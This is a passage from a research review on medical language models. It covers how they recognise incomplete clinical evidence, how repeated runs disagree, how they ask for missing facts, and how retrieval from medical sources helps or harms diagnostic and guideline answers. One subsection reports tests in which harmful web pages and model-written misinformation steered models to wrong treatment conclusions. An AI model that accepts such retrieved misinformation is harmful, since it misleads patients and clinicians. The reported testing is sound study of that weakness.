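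In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize that a clinical note does not support a firm diagnosis. They used 24,367 hospital notes, half of which lacked some of the evidence that diagnostic criteria require. Before training, the best of four models with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.057 at recognizing these notes. The score appears to be the share of such notes that a model flagged, in which case flipping a coin would have scored much higher. After training on notes labeled according to the criteria, the models, which the researchers called ConfiDx, scored 0.59 to 0.66. They averaged 0.47 on diseases absent from the training notes and 0.50 on notes from another institution.

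One note described a patient with acute liver failure but did not rule out a history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The untrained Llama 3.1 70B diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis and called the information sufficient. The trained version diagnosed acute liver failure and pointed out the missing history.

Larger commercial models were better at recognizing uncertainty than the untrained models, but worse than ConfiDx. On published case reports, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 52% accuracy, compared with 80% to 90% for ConfiDx. Newer commercial models may do better.

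ConfiDx could often warn a doctor that a note was incomplete, but even it usually failed to explain what was missing. Its scores for explaining the uncertainty were only 0.21 to 0.25.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, developed a method called SuffiCE that trains a model to judge, before it answers, whether it has enough evidence. They start by making several versions of each case, which all include the patient's history but add different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. The model answers each version ten times at temperature 1, and the share of correct answers is its success rate, s, for that version.

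They then show the model each version and ask it to choose between A, for answering now, and S, for seeking more information. Its confidence is the probability it gives to A:

c = exp(z(A)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(S))],

where z is the score the model gives each letter. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all versions:

−s ln c − (1 − s) ln(1 − c).

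If four of the ten answers are correct, s is 0.4, and the quantity is smallest, at 0.67, when the confidence c is also 0.4. It rises to 1.95 when c is 0.96. Calculating s requires knowing the correct diagnosis, but after training the model needs only the evidence to produce c.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two clinical datasets. MIMIC has emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, and the model chooses among them. MedQA has cases based on licensing exam questions, and the model names the diagnosis without a list of options. The table gives results before and after training. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and success rate, so lower is better. For example, a confidence of 0.9 in a version with a success rate of 0.4 contributes a squared difference of 0.25.

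| Model | MIMIC AUROC | MIMIC Brier | MedQA AUROC | MedQA Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.686 → 0.844 | 0.219 → 0.105 | 0.707 → 0.795 | 0.223 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.788 → 0.857 | 0.127 → 0.080 | 0.744 → 0.826 | 0.143 → 0.091 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.689 → 0.819 | 0.124 → 0.098 | 0.746 → 0.815 | 0.268 → 0.107 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.761 → 0.830 | 0.143 → 0.085 | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.132 → 0.103 |

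Rescaling the models' confidence, without SuffiCE, could have produced much of the improvement in the Brier score. Kimi K2.6 was underconfident before training, and rescaling its confidence cut its Brier score on MIMIC from 0.219 to 0.124. The AUROC is better evidence that SuffiCE taught the models something, because it depends only on which versions a model is more confident about, and rescaling cannot change that.

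A model can also improve its AUROC by learning which patients are hard to diagnose, regardless of the evidence it has. Li and colleagues therefore compared versions of the same case and checked whether the model's confidence rose most when new evidence raised its success rate most. Training increased the correlation between the two for Kimi K2.6 from 0.32 to 0.47 on MIMIC and from 0.41 to 0.47 on MedQA, so the model's confidence followed changes in the evidence better, but still far from perfectly.

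One MedQA case described a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B performed when given different evidence.

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
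| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The X-ray showed a blockage, which was a reason to do a biopsy, but only the biopsy could confirm the cause. The trained model was still too confident when it had only the patient's history. But a hospital that required 80% confidence would have stopped the model from answering until it had the biopsy result.

A hospital would probably need to train the model on cases like its own. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA and tested it on MIMIC, its AUROC improved from 0.689 to 0.746, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167.

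Li and colleagues judge whether evidence is sufficient by how often the model succeeds with it, not by whether it includes every fact on a required list. The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one model but not for another. Across the MedQA test versions, Qwen3.5-4B was right 44% of the time and Kimi K2.6 71%, although both received the same facts. A hospital that switched models would have to measure again which notes are sufficient.

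This also makes it harder to separate missing case evidence from missing reference evidence, since a model with more medical knowledge may be able to make a diagnosis from fewer facts about the patient. In principle, a textbook passage could help a weaker model in the same way, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### The effect on disagreement

Few of these experiments can show whether missing facts make a model's runs disagree. Wong and colleagues calculated entropy only from the confidence scores within a single list. At temperature 0, Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, and Ling measured accuracy and the probability the model assigned to each diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models recognized uncertainty, and Liao and colleagues measured preferences between diagnoses. Li and colleagues ran the model ten times on each version but used only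 the number of correct answers.

We can still infer some disagreement from those numbers. In the Hirschsprung case, two of the ten answers were correct with the history alone, so the runs must have disagreed. All ten were correct with the X-ray and biopsy, so adding the missing facts about the patient removed the disagreement. But when none of the ten answers is correct, the success rate doesn't show whether the runs made different mistakes or all made the same one.

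Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the connection more directly in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. They gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of the information in each of 583 cases, in six steps. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the amount of information. If missing facts cause disagreement, agreement between repeated answers should have risen too.

The researchers calculated the correlation between accuracy and 27 measures of confidence across the six steps. Thirteen were based on agreement between repeated answers. The table compares two of these with the confidence the models stated when asked. DDXPlus contains synthetic patients, and MediTOD contains conversations between doctors and patients.

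| Model and measure | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1, share giving the most common answer | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1, stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1, share giving the most common answer | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On MedQA, the runs agreed more as the cases became more complete. The link was weaker on the other two datasets and could have been due to chance, since with only six steps a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Some other agreement measures did better, including three with correlations of about 0.87 for GPT-4.1 on MediTOD, but none was reliable across both models and all three datasets. Stated confidence followed accuracy more closely, although on MedQA it was worse than agreement at separating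 right answers from wrong ones.

Ren and colleagues suggest that models favor common diseases when they have little information. If a patient reports only a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model may output flu on every run. The runs then agree because the model has so little information about the patient. More information could even increase disagreement if it led the model to diagnose pneumonia on some runs.

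The two questions that Abbasian and colleagues ran 500 times also had opposite results. With symptoms missing, each model's answers stayed within one broad category on the viral pharyngitis question, but not on the heart disease question. GPT-5.5's category entropy on the heart disease question fell from 1.13 bits to zero after the program asked about the missing symptoms. But the program had already settled on a diagnosis before the repeated runs began, so this does not show that the added symptom information alone removed the disagreement.

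A missing patient fact sometimes causes disagreement, but a hospital needs to know how often disagreement means that a fact is missing. This depends on how common missing facts are. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of American primary care clinics in which 13.6% of visits had missing clinical information. Suppose a model's runs disagree on 60% of cases with a missing fact and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 visits, 136 would have missing information, and the runs would disagree on 82 of those and 173 of the other 864. Only about a third of the disagreements would involve a missing fact, even though a missing fact triples the chance of disagreement in this example.

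### Asking, testing and looking things up

When a fact is missing, someone still has to identify it. Ling compared the facts the model requested with those it ranked most useful in hindsight, when it could see the whole case but not the correct diagnosis. The model was right in 73.5% of cases when given its three highest-ranked facts, compared with 33.1% after making three requests.

About 59% of the model's requests produced a new fact, 25% repeated information it already had and 16% matched nothing in the case. Three requests therefore produced only 2.1 new facts on average. But when Ling limited the hindsight version to the same number of facts, its accuracy was still 63.0%, so the choice of facts explains most of the gap. On a subset of 120 cases, the model did no better when it could choose from a menu of possible requests. The comparison with the hindsight version is somewhat unfair,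 because that version can use the results to choose the most revealing facts, which a doctor deciding whether to order a scan cannot do.

The timing of questions can also matter. In *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o interviewed simulated patients from 4,421 cases, asking up to 20 questions each. In one test, the researchers told the model to wait until the second, fifth or tenth turn before asking questions that would distinguish between its leading diagnoses. Starting at the tenth turn gave the highest accuracy, with a difference of 18.1% from starting at the second. A model that narrows its questions too early may waste them on weak guesses.

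The full system also listed the missing facts that would help most, summarized the conversation, consulted models acting as specialists and searched a graph of medical knowledge. It closed 52.3% of the accuracy gap between a simpler interviewer and a model that saw the whole case. The simulated patients answered "I don't know" when asked for a fact the case did not contain, so better questions could not recover anything missing from the record.

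Looking up medical sources can help a model decide what to ask. Ren and colleagues' method, MedConf, takes a model's diagnosis and retrieves 15 passages about it from sources such as textbooks and PubMed. The model turns the passages into a list of expected symptoms and marks each one as supported by the patient's information, contradicted by it or missing. MedConf then calculates a confidence score based on how many important symptoms are supported. In their example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever is diagnosed with appendicitis. The fever supports the diagnosis, but other decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is only 30 out of 100. On DDXPlus with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 existing methods.

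The retrieved passages can show which information about the patient is missing, but they don't contain it. If the model learns from a guideline that the woman needs a D-dimer test, the hospital still has to run the test if the chance of a clot is above the testing threshold, and someone has to ask her about recent operations.

Some of these experiments hide this difference because their simulated patients can supply a laboratory result as quickly as a symptom. In a real emergency department, the result may not exist yet, and getting it takes time and may carry risks. Abbasian and colleagues propose that software should search the patient's health record and connected devices first, and ask the patient only if the answer isn't there.

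## Comparisons of the same model with and without retrieved medical sources

The third claim is that retrieval corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Researchers can test this by having a model answer the same questions with and without retrieved passages. Weaker models usually improve with retrieval, while the strongest ones often improve little or do worse. The effect also depends on the task, because a guideline contains the answers to questions about its own recommendations but does not contain a patient's diagnosis.

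### What a conventional search finds

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, evaluated retrieval from the search to the final answer. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 practice cases for the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. Each question had a list, drawn from an expert's answer, of facts that an adequate answer must include. Nine medical students and nine residents or fellows then made 80,482 judgments about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

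The researchers based their conventional design on a survey of 35 published systems. The software used the question itself as the query and searched a library of PubMed articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. It then gave the model the 16 closest passages.

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the essential facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. The search found nothing relevant for 37% of the exam cases and 25% of the patients' questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because the software looks for text that resembles the query. A model may need the findings that distinguish one disease from another, but a passage about those findings may not look much like the case being diagnosed.

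Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%. The search therefore missed most of the essential facts, and the passages the models cited left out some of the facts it had found.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, attribute more of the problem to models making poor use of the evidence. They tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four sources. Retrieval usually changed the average score by only one or two points, and posts from Yahoo Answers helped about as much as medical textbooks. But changing the source would also have made little difference if few passages from any source were relevant.

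*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, provides better evidence that models misuse good passages. The system's library held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, yet adding passages did not improve the answers. Scores fell by 0.01 on the study's scale for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion.

### How retrieval breaks a correct answer

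In the study by Kim and colleagues, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, which could easily be noise because the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. On a larger set of 308 exam cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%.

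Some errors came from passages that were on the right topic but did not answer the question. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used this dose to measure how the body processes the drug and had not examined safety. In another case, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, and the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, which Llama used in its answer.

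Retrieval can also make a model leave out something it would otherwise have included. When the search failed to find an essential fact, Llama's average score for covering that fact was 39.4%, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. GPT-4o's score fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. When the search found the fact and the model cited the passage, the scores rose by 5.2 points for Llama and 3.1 for GPT-4o. The increases are harder to interpret than the decreases, which depend only on what the search found. The increases also depend on what the model cited, and a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage about it.

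For the woman with chest pain, a search that returned only pages about heart attacks could have this effect. The model might list pulmonary embolism on its own but leave it out after reading 16 passages that never mention it. A doctor would have trouble noticing the omission, because the rest of the answer could be accurate and well cited.

### Two repairs and their effect on nine models

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question first and used its reasoning and answer as the query. If the model's reasoning points to a clot in the lungs, the query will probably include that term, which brings it closer to the relevant passages. But the model's first answer can vary between runs, so the retrieved passages may vary too.

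To remove irrelevant passages, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the experts' judgments. This filter checked the 256 closest passages and kept those it classified as containing supporting evidence. If it rejected all of them, the model answered without retrieved passages. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of relevant passages it kept and the share of kept passages that were relevant, was 0.62 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.44 without training for the task.

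The researchers called the combination enhanced retrieval and tested it on new questions, including 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical exam sets and 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA journals. Each challenge describes a patient and gives four options for either the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so the scores reflect both diagnosis and management. The table shows each model's accuracy without retrieval and the change in percentage points with each kind of retrieval.

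| Model | Exams, no retrieval | Conventional | Enhanced | JAMA, no retrieval | Conventional | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | | | |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | | | |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
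| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Enhanced retrieval was better than conventional retrieval for every model, but it did not improve on no retrieval for the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4. Conventional retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models on the exam questions and of all four models on the JAMA cases. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 5.0 points on the JAMA cases, so at least 6% of the answers it got right without retrieval must have become wrong with it, and more if retrieval also corrected some wrong answers.

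Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in textbooks and PubMed, so the retrieved passages add little but can still cause errors. A simpler explanation may be enough: strong models have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that retrieval can make wrong. If enhanced retrieval corrected 20% of each model's wrong answers and made 6% of its right ones wrong, scores on the exam questions would change by +6.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, +2.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.5 for GPT-5.4. Changes calculated from these two rates are within 1.5 points of the results for all nine models, although the true rates may differ between models.

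At those rates, retrieval does more harm than good when a model's error rate is below about 23%. Newer models can have much lower error rates on ordinary cases. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least 97.9% of Xia's Shanghai cases right, so retrieval that corrected 20% of the model's errors would still do more harm than good if it made more than about 0.4% of the model's right answers wrong.

These results apply to systems that retrieve for every question, since Kim and colleagues did not test any that choose when to search.

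### Conflicting results on exam questions

Some researchers have found much larger gains. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 practice questions for the US cardiology board exam. With access to a library of 123 guideline and textbook documents, all 14 improved, nine by a statistically significant amount. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%. DeepSeek R1, the strongest model, rose only 1.2 points, to 88.1%, and that gain could be due to chance.

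Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising 32.6 points to 57.5%. Without retrieval, it tended to choose option A whatever the question, but it stopped doing so when given retrieved passages. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting this bias rather than from supplying knowledge about the heart.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the opposite for the same small model. Its average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions fell from 82.8% without retrieval to between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the source. The two studies used different questions and libraries. On questions from one licensing exam set, Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 83.8% for this model without retrieval, while Kim and colleagues report 67.2%. Scoring methods or prompts probably differ too, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies.

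The library and the search method probably explain part of the conflict. Tarabanis and colleagues used sources that closely matched the questions and let each model rewrite its own query. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also found that textbook passages improved scores on licensing exam questions, and that the best design rewrote the query and then reordered the results. But when Kim and colleagues limited enhanced retrieval to textbooks, guidelines and a medical reference work, accuracy on the JAMA cases fell below the level without retrieval, so a narrower library is not always better. They recommend comparing retrieval with the same model alone, on cases like those expected in practice, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search software or the library changes.

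### Diagnosing patients from hospital records

The best evidence on diagnosis in these comparisons comes from 2,019 dermatology consultations in the Yale New Haven Health System. Kim and colleagues gave the models the part of each consultation note that came before the doctor's assessment, without any photographs, and had them rank possible diagnoses without a list of options. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched a diagnosis the dermatology service recorded at the end of the consultation.

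With enhanced retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B put a recorded diagnosis first in 54.7% of cases, up 10.5 points from its result without retrieval, a net gain of about 212 patients. Conventional retrieval raised its result by 8.2 points. Llama 3.1 70B reached 64.0% with enhanced retrieval, a gain of 5.3 points, but conventional retrieval made no significant difference to its result.

The share of recorded diagnoses that appeared anywhere in the top five rose less, by 5.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. Retrieval seems to have helped the larger model mostly by moving the right disease up the list rather than adding a disease it had missed.

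The hospital's data rules didn't allow GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 to be tested on these patient records, so the clearest gains in diagnosing real patients come from the two models that did worst on the exam questions. GPT-5.4 might have lost accuracy on the records, as it did on the JAMA cases.

Two dermatology residents also rated Llama 3.1 8B's diagnoses for 40 of the patients, without knowing which answers had used retrieval. A senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The table shows how often at least one diagnosis near the top of the list was clinically appropriate, and how often the list omitted a severe or urgent diagnosis recorded for the patient.

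| Rating | No retrieval | Conventional | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in first place | 55.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Appropriate diagnosis in top three | 72.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Severe or urgent diagnosis missed | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The lists scored higher on average with enhanced retrieval but missed dangerous diagnoses just as often, so a higher average score does not guarantee fewer dangerous misses. With only 40 patients, all the results are uncertain, and enhanced retrieval's 10-point advantage over conventional retrieval in the top three could easily be due to chance.

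A weakness of enhanced retrieval is that the search depends on the model's first guess. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the model initially favored parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus. The software therefore searched for parvovirus and found no evidence for ehrlichiosis. In six of 27 JAMA cases checked, none of the first eight passages found by enhanced retrieval were relevant, compared with five cases for conventional retrieval.

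Searching for the model's first guess is a serious problem when the error is stable, because every run will search for the same wrong disease and may find passages that seem to support it. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) proposes a search that steers away from passages about diseases the model expects to be confused with the right one. That could help when the first guess is correct. But if the patient had ehrlichiosis and the model guessed parvovirus, it might treat ehrlichiosis as the disease to rule out, and the method might then push the search even further from the answer.

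### Smaller studies of diagnosis

Retrieval from a specialist library may help even fairly strong models with unusual diseases. *JADE* describes a system for diagnosing jawbone lesions with a library that experts in oral radiology assembled. On 25 cases, four models including GPT-5 got 9 to 13 right on their own and 15 to 20 right with the library. GPT-5 got 20 right with the library, at least seven more than without it. This fits the break-even rule, since the models got 12 to 16 cases wrong on their own and so had many errors to repair. But 25 cases is a small sample, and the result may not extend to more common diseases.

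In rheumatology, *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* found that retrieval generally improved diagnosis, most consistently for small models. The best diagnostic score with retrieval was 72%, but another model scored 71% without it, so choosing a better model could have achieved almost as much as adding retrieval.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review, found that systems with retrieval, extra training or agents that reason in several steps put the right disease first 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for models on their own. In the four papers that compared both on the same cases, the gains ranged from 4.5 to 36 percentage points. Because the review grouped these additions together, these figures do not show how much retrieval contributed.

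The choice of answer key can also be a problem. In one study of 1,000 hospital patients, retrieval raised the share of diagnoses that GPT-4 found, measured against the diagnosis codes in the hospital's billing records. Saderi, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Peer Review of "Towards Evaluating the Diagnostic Ability of LLMs"*, warn that billing codes can be incomplete. They also say the study gave too little detail about what the software retrieved and how.

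Retrieved text may contain the answer. *MEMOIR-VLM* tested a system for classifying patients as having dementia, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. The system retrieved captions that included the true diagnoses, and a model that read them was right 94.7% of the time. After the researchers hid the diagnoses, no language model beat the 67.3% accuracy of choosing the most common diagnosis among similar patients. A hospital that retrieves old records to test a diagnostic system could make the same mistake of leaving the diagnoses in them.

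For some diseases, nobody seems to have compared the same model's diagnoses with and without retrieval. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, three of them on diagnosis. Only one of the 11 used retrieval, in a chatbot for caregivers, where it improved usability but not accuracy.

### Questions about guidelines

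Retrieval helps more with questions about what a guideline recommends. For *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) wrote 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on strokes and one on narrowed arteries in the neck. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly on its own and 57.6% when it could search the guidelines. The share of answers that were wrong, rather than just inaccurate, fell from 32.9% to 15.3%.

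The researchers also examined the remaining wrong answers from the four models they tested with retrieval. They traced 80% of these to the search, which sometimes returned passages about the wrong procedure or tables that the software had made unreadable. Another 16% came from faulty reasoning about good passages. These proportions could be quite different for diagnosis, where a model has to combine the source with the patient's findings.

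In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer. Most of the questions asked for facts from the guideline or the strength of its recommendations, and only five described a patient. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 and noted whether it contained a false or invented claim. The table shows the results with and without access to the guideline.

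| Model | Change in accuracy score | False claims without guideline | False claims with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% | 4% |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, but every model made far fewer false claims. When the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, it scored 4.96 out of 5 and made no false claims.

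The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. Three surgeons also rated the answers without being told which had used the guideline, but they guessed this correctly 98.5% of the time, so their ratings may have reflected their expectations. Claude's scores agreed closely with theirs and may share the same bias. In an earlier round, surgeons had found false claims in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, compared with the 36% that Claude found. Retrieval probably reduced false claims, but the number found depends heavily on the rater.

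Both studies took their reference answers from the same documents that the models could search. This is a fair way to test a tool for looking up guidelines, but the results are poor evidence of how well a model diagnoses.

### A guideline that did not help

Retrieval does not always help, even with guideline questions. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) used 28 true-or-false questions about preventing infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. Some patients need antibiotics before dental work to prevent it. The models could search the American Heart Association's 2021 guidance on this.

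Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with the guideline than without it, while GPT-4o stayed at 78.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the results without retrieval came from an earlier study by the same group, so changes to the models between the two studies may have contributed. When the prompt began by describing the model as an experienced dentist, Gemini did slightly better with the guideline than without it, but Claude still did worse. The study is weak evidence that retrieval did harm, but it shows that giving a model the right document does not guarantee a clear improvement.

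The researchers suggest that the models had already learned this widely known guideline in training. The guideline also puts much of its key information in tables, which the search may have handled badly. Retrieval did fix one problem from the earlier study, in which GPT-4o had cited outdated information from the 2007 version. Every model now correctly identified the 2021 guideline as the current one.

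Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often consistently wrong, even with the guideline in its prompt. It got 42.1% of the answers right, which is worse than flipping a coin, but gave the same answer in all five runs on 27 of the 28 questions. These figures imply that it was right every time on 11 questions, wrong every time on 16, and right in four of five runs on the remaining one. Checking for disagreement between runs would have flagged only that last question, which the model usually answered correctly.

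In *Re*, a letter about the study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) add that overall accuracy does not show how harmful each error is. Telling a dentist to withhold antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is much more dangerous than recommending them for someone who does not need them.

### Harmful and misleading documents

The search may also return a document that is wrong. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, asked six models whether various treatments work, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy. They gave the models one document at a time. Some were web pages that human assessors had classified as helpful or harmful, and others were misinformation written by a language model. The table shows how often two of the models reached the correct conclusion on 27 questions about general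 health.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Misinformation written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% |

A helpful page corrected most of the errors, but a harmful page lowered accuracy far more than a helpful one raised it. Harmful pages affected GPT-4.1 less on 22 questions about COVID-19, where its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 70.3%. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the models more carefully to handle misinformation about the pandemic.

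A helpful document can partly offset a harmful one. When the question's wording agreed with the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right only 1.7% of the time after being given the worst kind of misinformation. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the documents. When eight of ten passages were helpful, the model often answered every question correctly.

The user's wording matters too. Some prompts assumed something false, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 66.7% of these questions correctly. A helpful page raised its accuracy to 93.0%, and a harmful one lowered it to 32.6%, so retrieval can correct a user's mistaken belief or reinforce it.

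The researchers also let software choose the ten most relevant passages from the whole collection. More than nine in ten of the chosen passages were misinformation written by models, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutrally worded general health questions correctly. But about three-quarters of the documents in the collection were such misinformation, far more than a hospital's guideline library should contain, so the test is more relevant to systems that search the open web.

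All of these questions were about treatments, so the study does not measure how much a misleading document would change a diagnosis. An outdated guideline might have a similar effect to a harmful web page, but Amirshahi and colleagues did not test that either.

### New guidelines, local protocols and patient records

Kim and colleagues argue that strong models still need retrieval, despite their own results. Benchmarks rarely include recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which a model cannot have learned in training. If a model gets nearly every question about a new guideline wrong without retrieval, there are very few correct answers that retrieval could make wrong.

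There is a good argument for retrieval on questions about guidelines. For example, older models would need to look up the severity categories in the American Heart Association's 2026 guideline on pulmonary embolism. The comparisons so far may understate the benefit, since the guidelines on mouth cancer and endocarditis both date from 2021 and the models could have learned them in training.

The argument is weaker for diagnosis. The new severity categories would help a doctor decide how to treat the woman with chest pain if she has a clot, but they would not help the doctor tell a clot from a heart attack. A local protocol might specify which scan to order at night, but that is also a decision about what to do next. New reference evidence can change a diagnosis when experts revise the criteria for a disease or describe a new disease, but this is probably uncommon in an emergency department.

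Unlike medical sources, patient records contain case evidence, such as the woman's knee operation. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, concludes that retrieval can make answers more specific by giving models access to a patient's full documentation. It also finds that most of the studies reported incomplete or unsafe recommendations. Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of retrieval, since they put each patient's note directly into the prompt and searched only a medical library. Records can also mislead, for example if an old note mentions a suspected disease that later tests ruled out.

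Retrieval might also be useful for its citations, even if it does not improve accuracy. *MAM-AI* makes this case for nurses and midwives, who could check each claim against a passage from a guideline. Such checks depend on relevant citations. With enhanced retrieval, 36.3% of the passages that Llama 3.1 8B cited on the JAMA cases were irrelevant, so a clinician who checked them would often find nothing to support or contradict the diagnosis.

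## Experiments that retrieve only when the model is uncertain

Always retrieving lowered the accuracy of some strong models, so one possible remedy is to retrieve only when a model seems unsure. She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical exam questions in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, using confidence signals such as agreement between repeated runs. Where retrieval helped most, no signal reliably separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They concluded that a medical system should always retrieve unless its developers know that the model's confidence is reliable on the questions it will face. Their results support this advice for some questions but not for others.

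### Five uncertainty signals and three sets of questions

The system first answers a multiple-choice question without retrieval. The model's first token is the letter of an option, so the system can read the probability of every option. It subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest to get a margin. If the margin reaches a set threshold, the system keeps the answer. If not, it finds the five closest documents, adds them to the prompt and uses the model's new answer.

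Suppose the options for the woman with chest pain are pulmonary embolism at 55%, acute coronary syndrome at 30% and pericarditis at 15%. The margin is 0.25, so the system would retrieve with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.2.

The other four signals were the highest probability, the entropy of the probabilities, the model's stated certainty from 1 to 5, and agreement between runs. To measure agreement, the researchers ran the model five times at temperature 0.7 and counted how many answers matched its top-scoring one.

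The main experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 500 questions from each of three sets. MedQA has licensing exam questions with four options, MMLU-Pro has health and biology questions with up to ten, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten.

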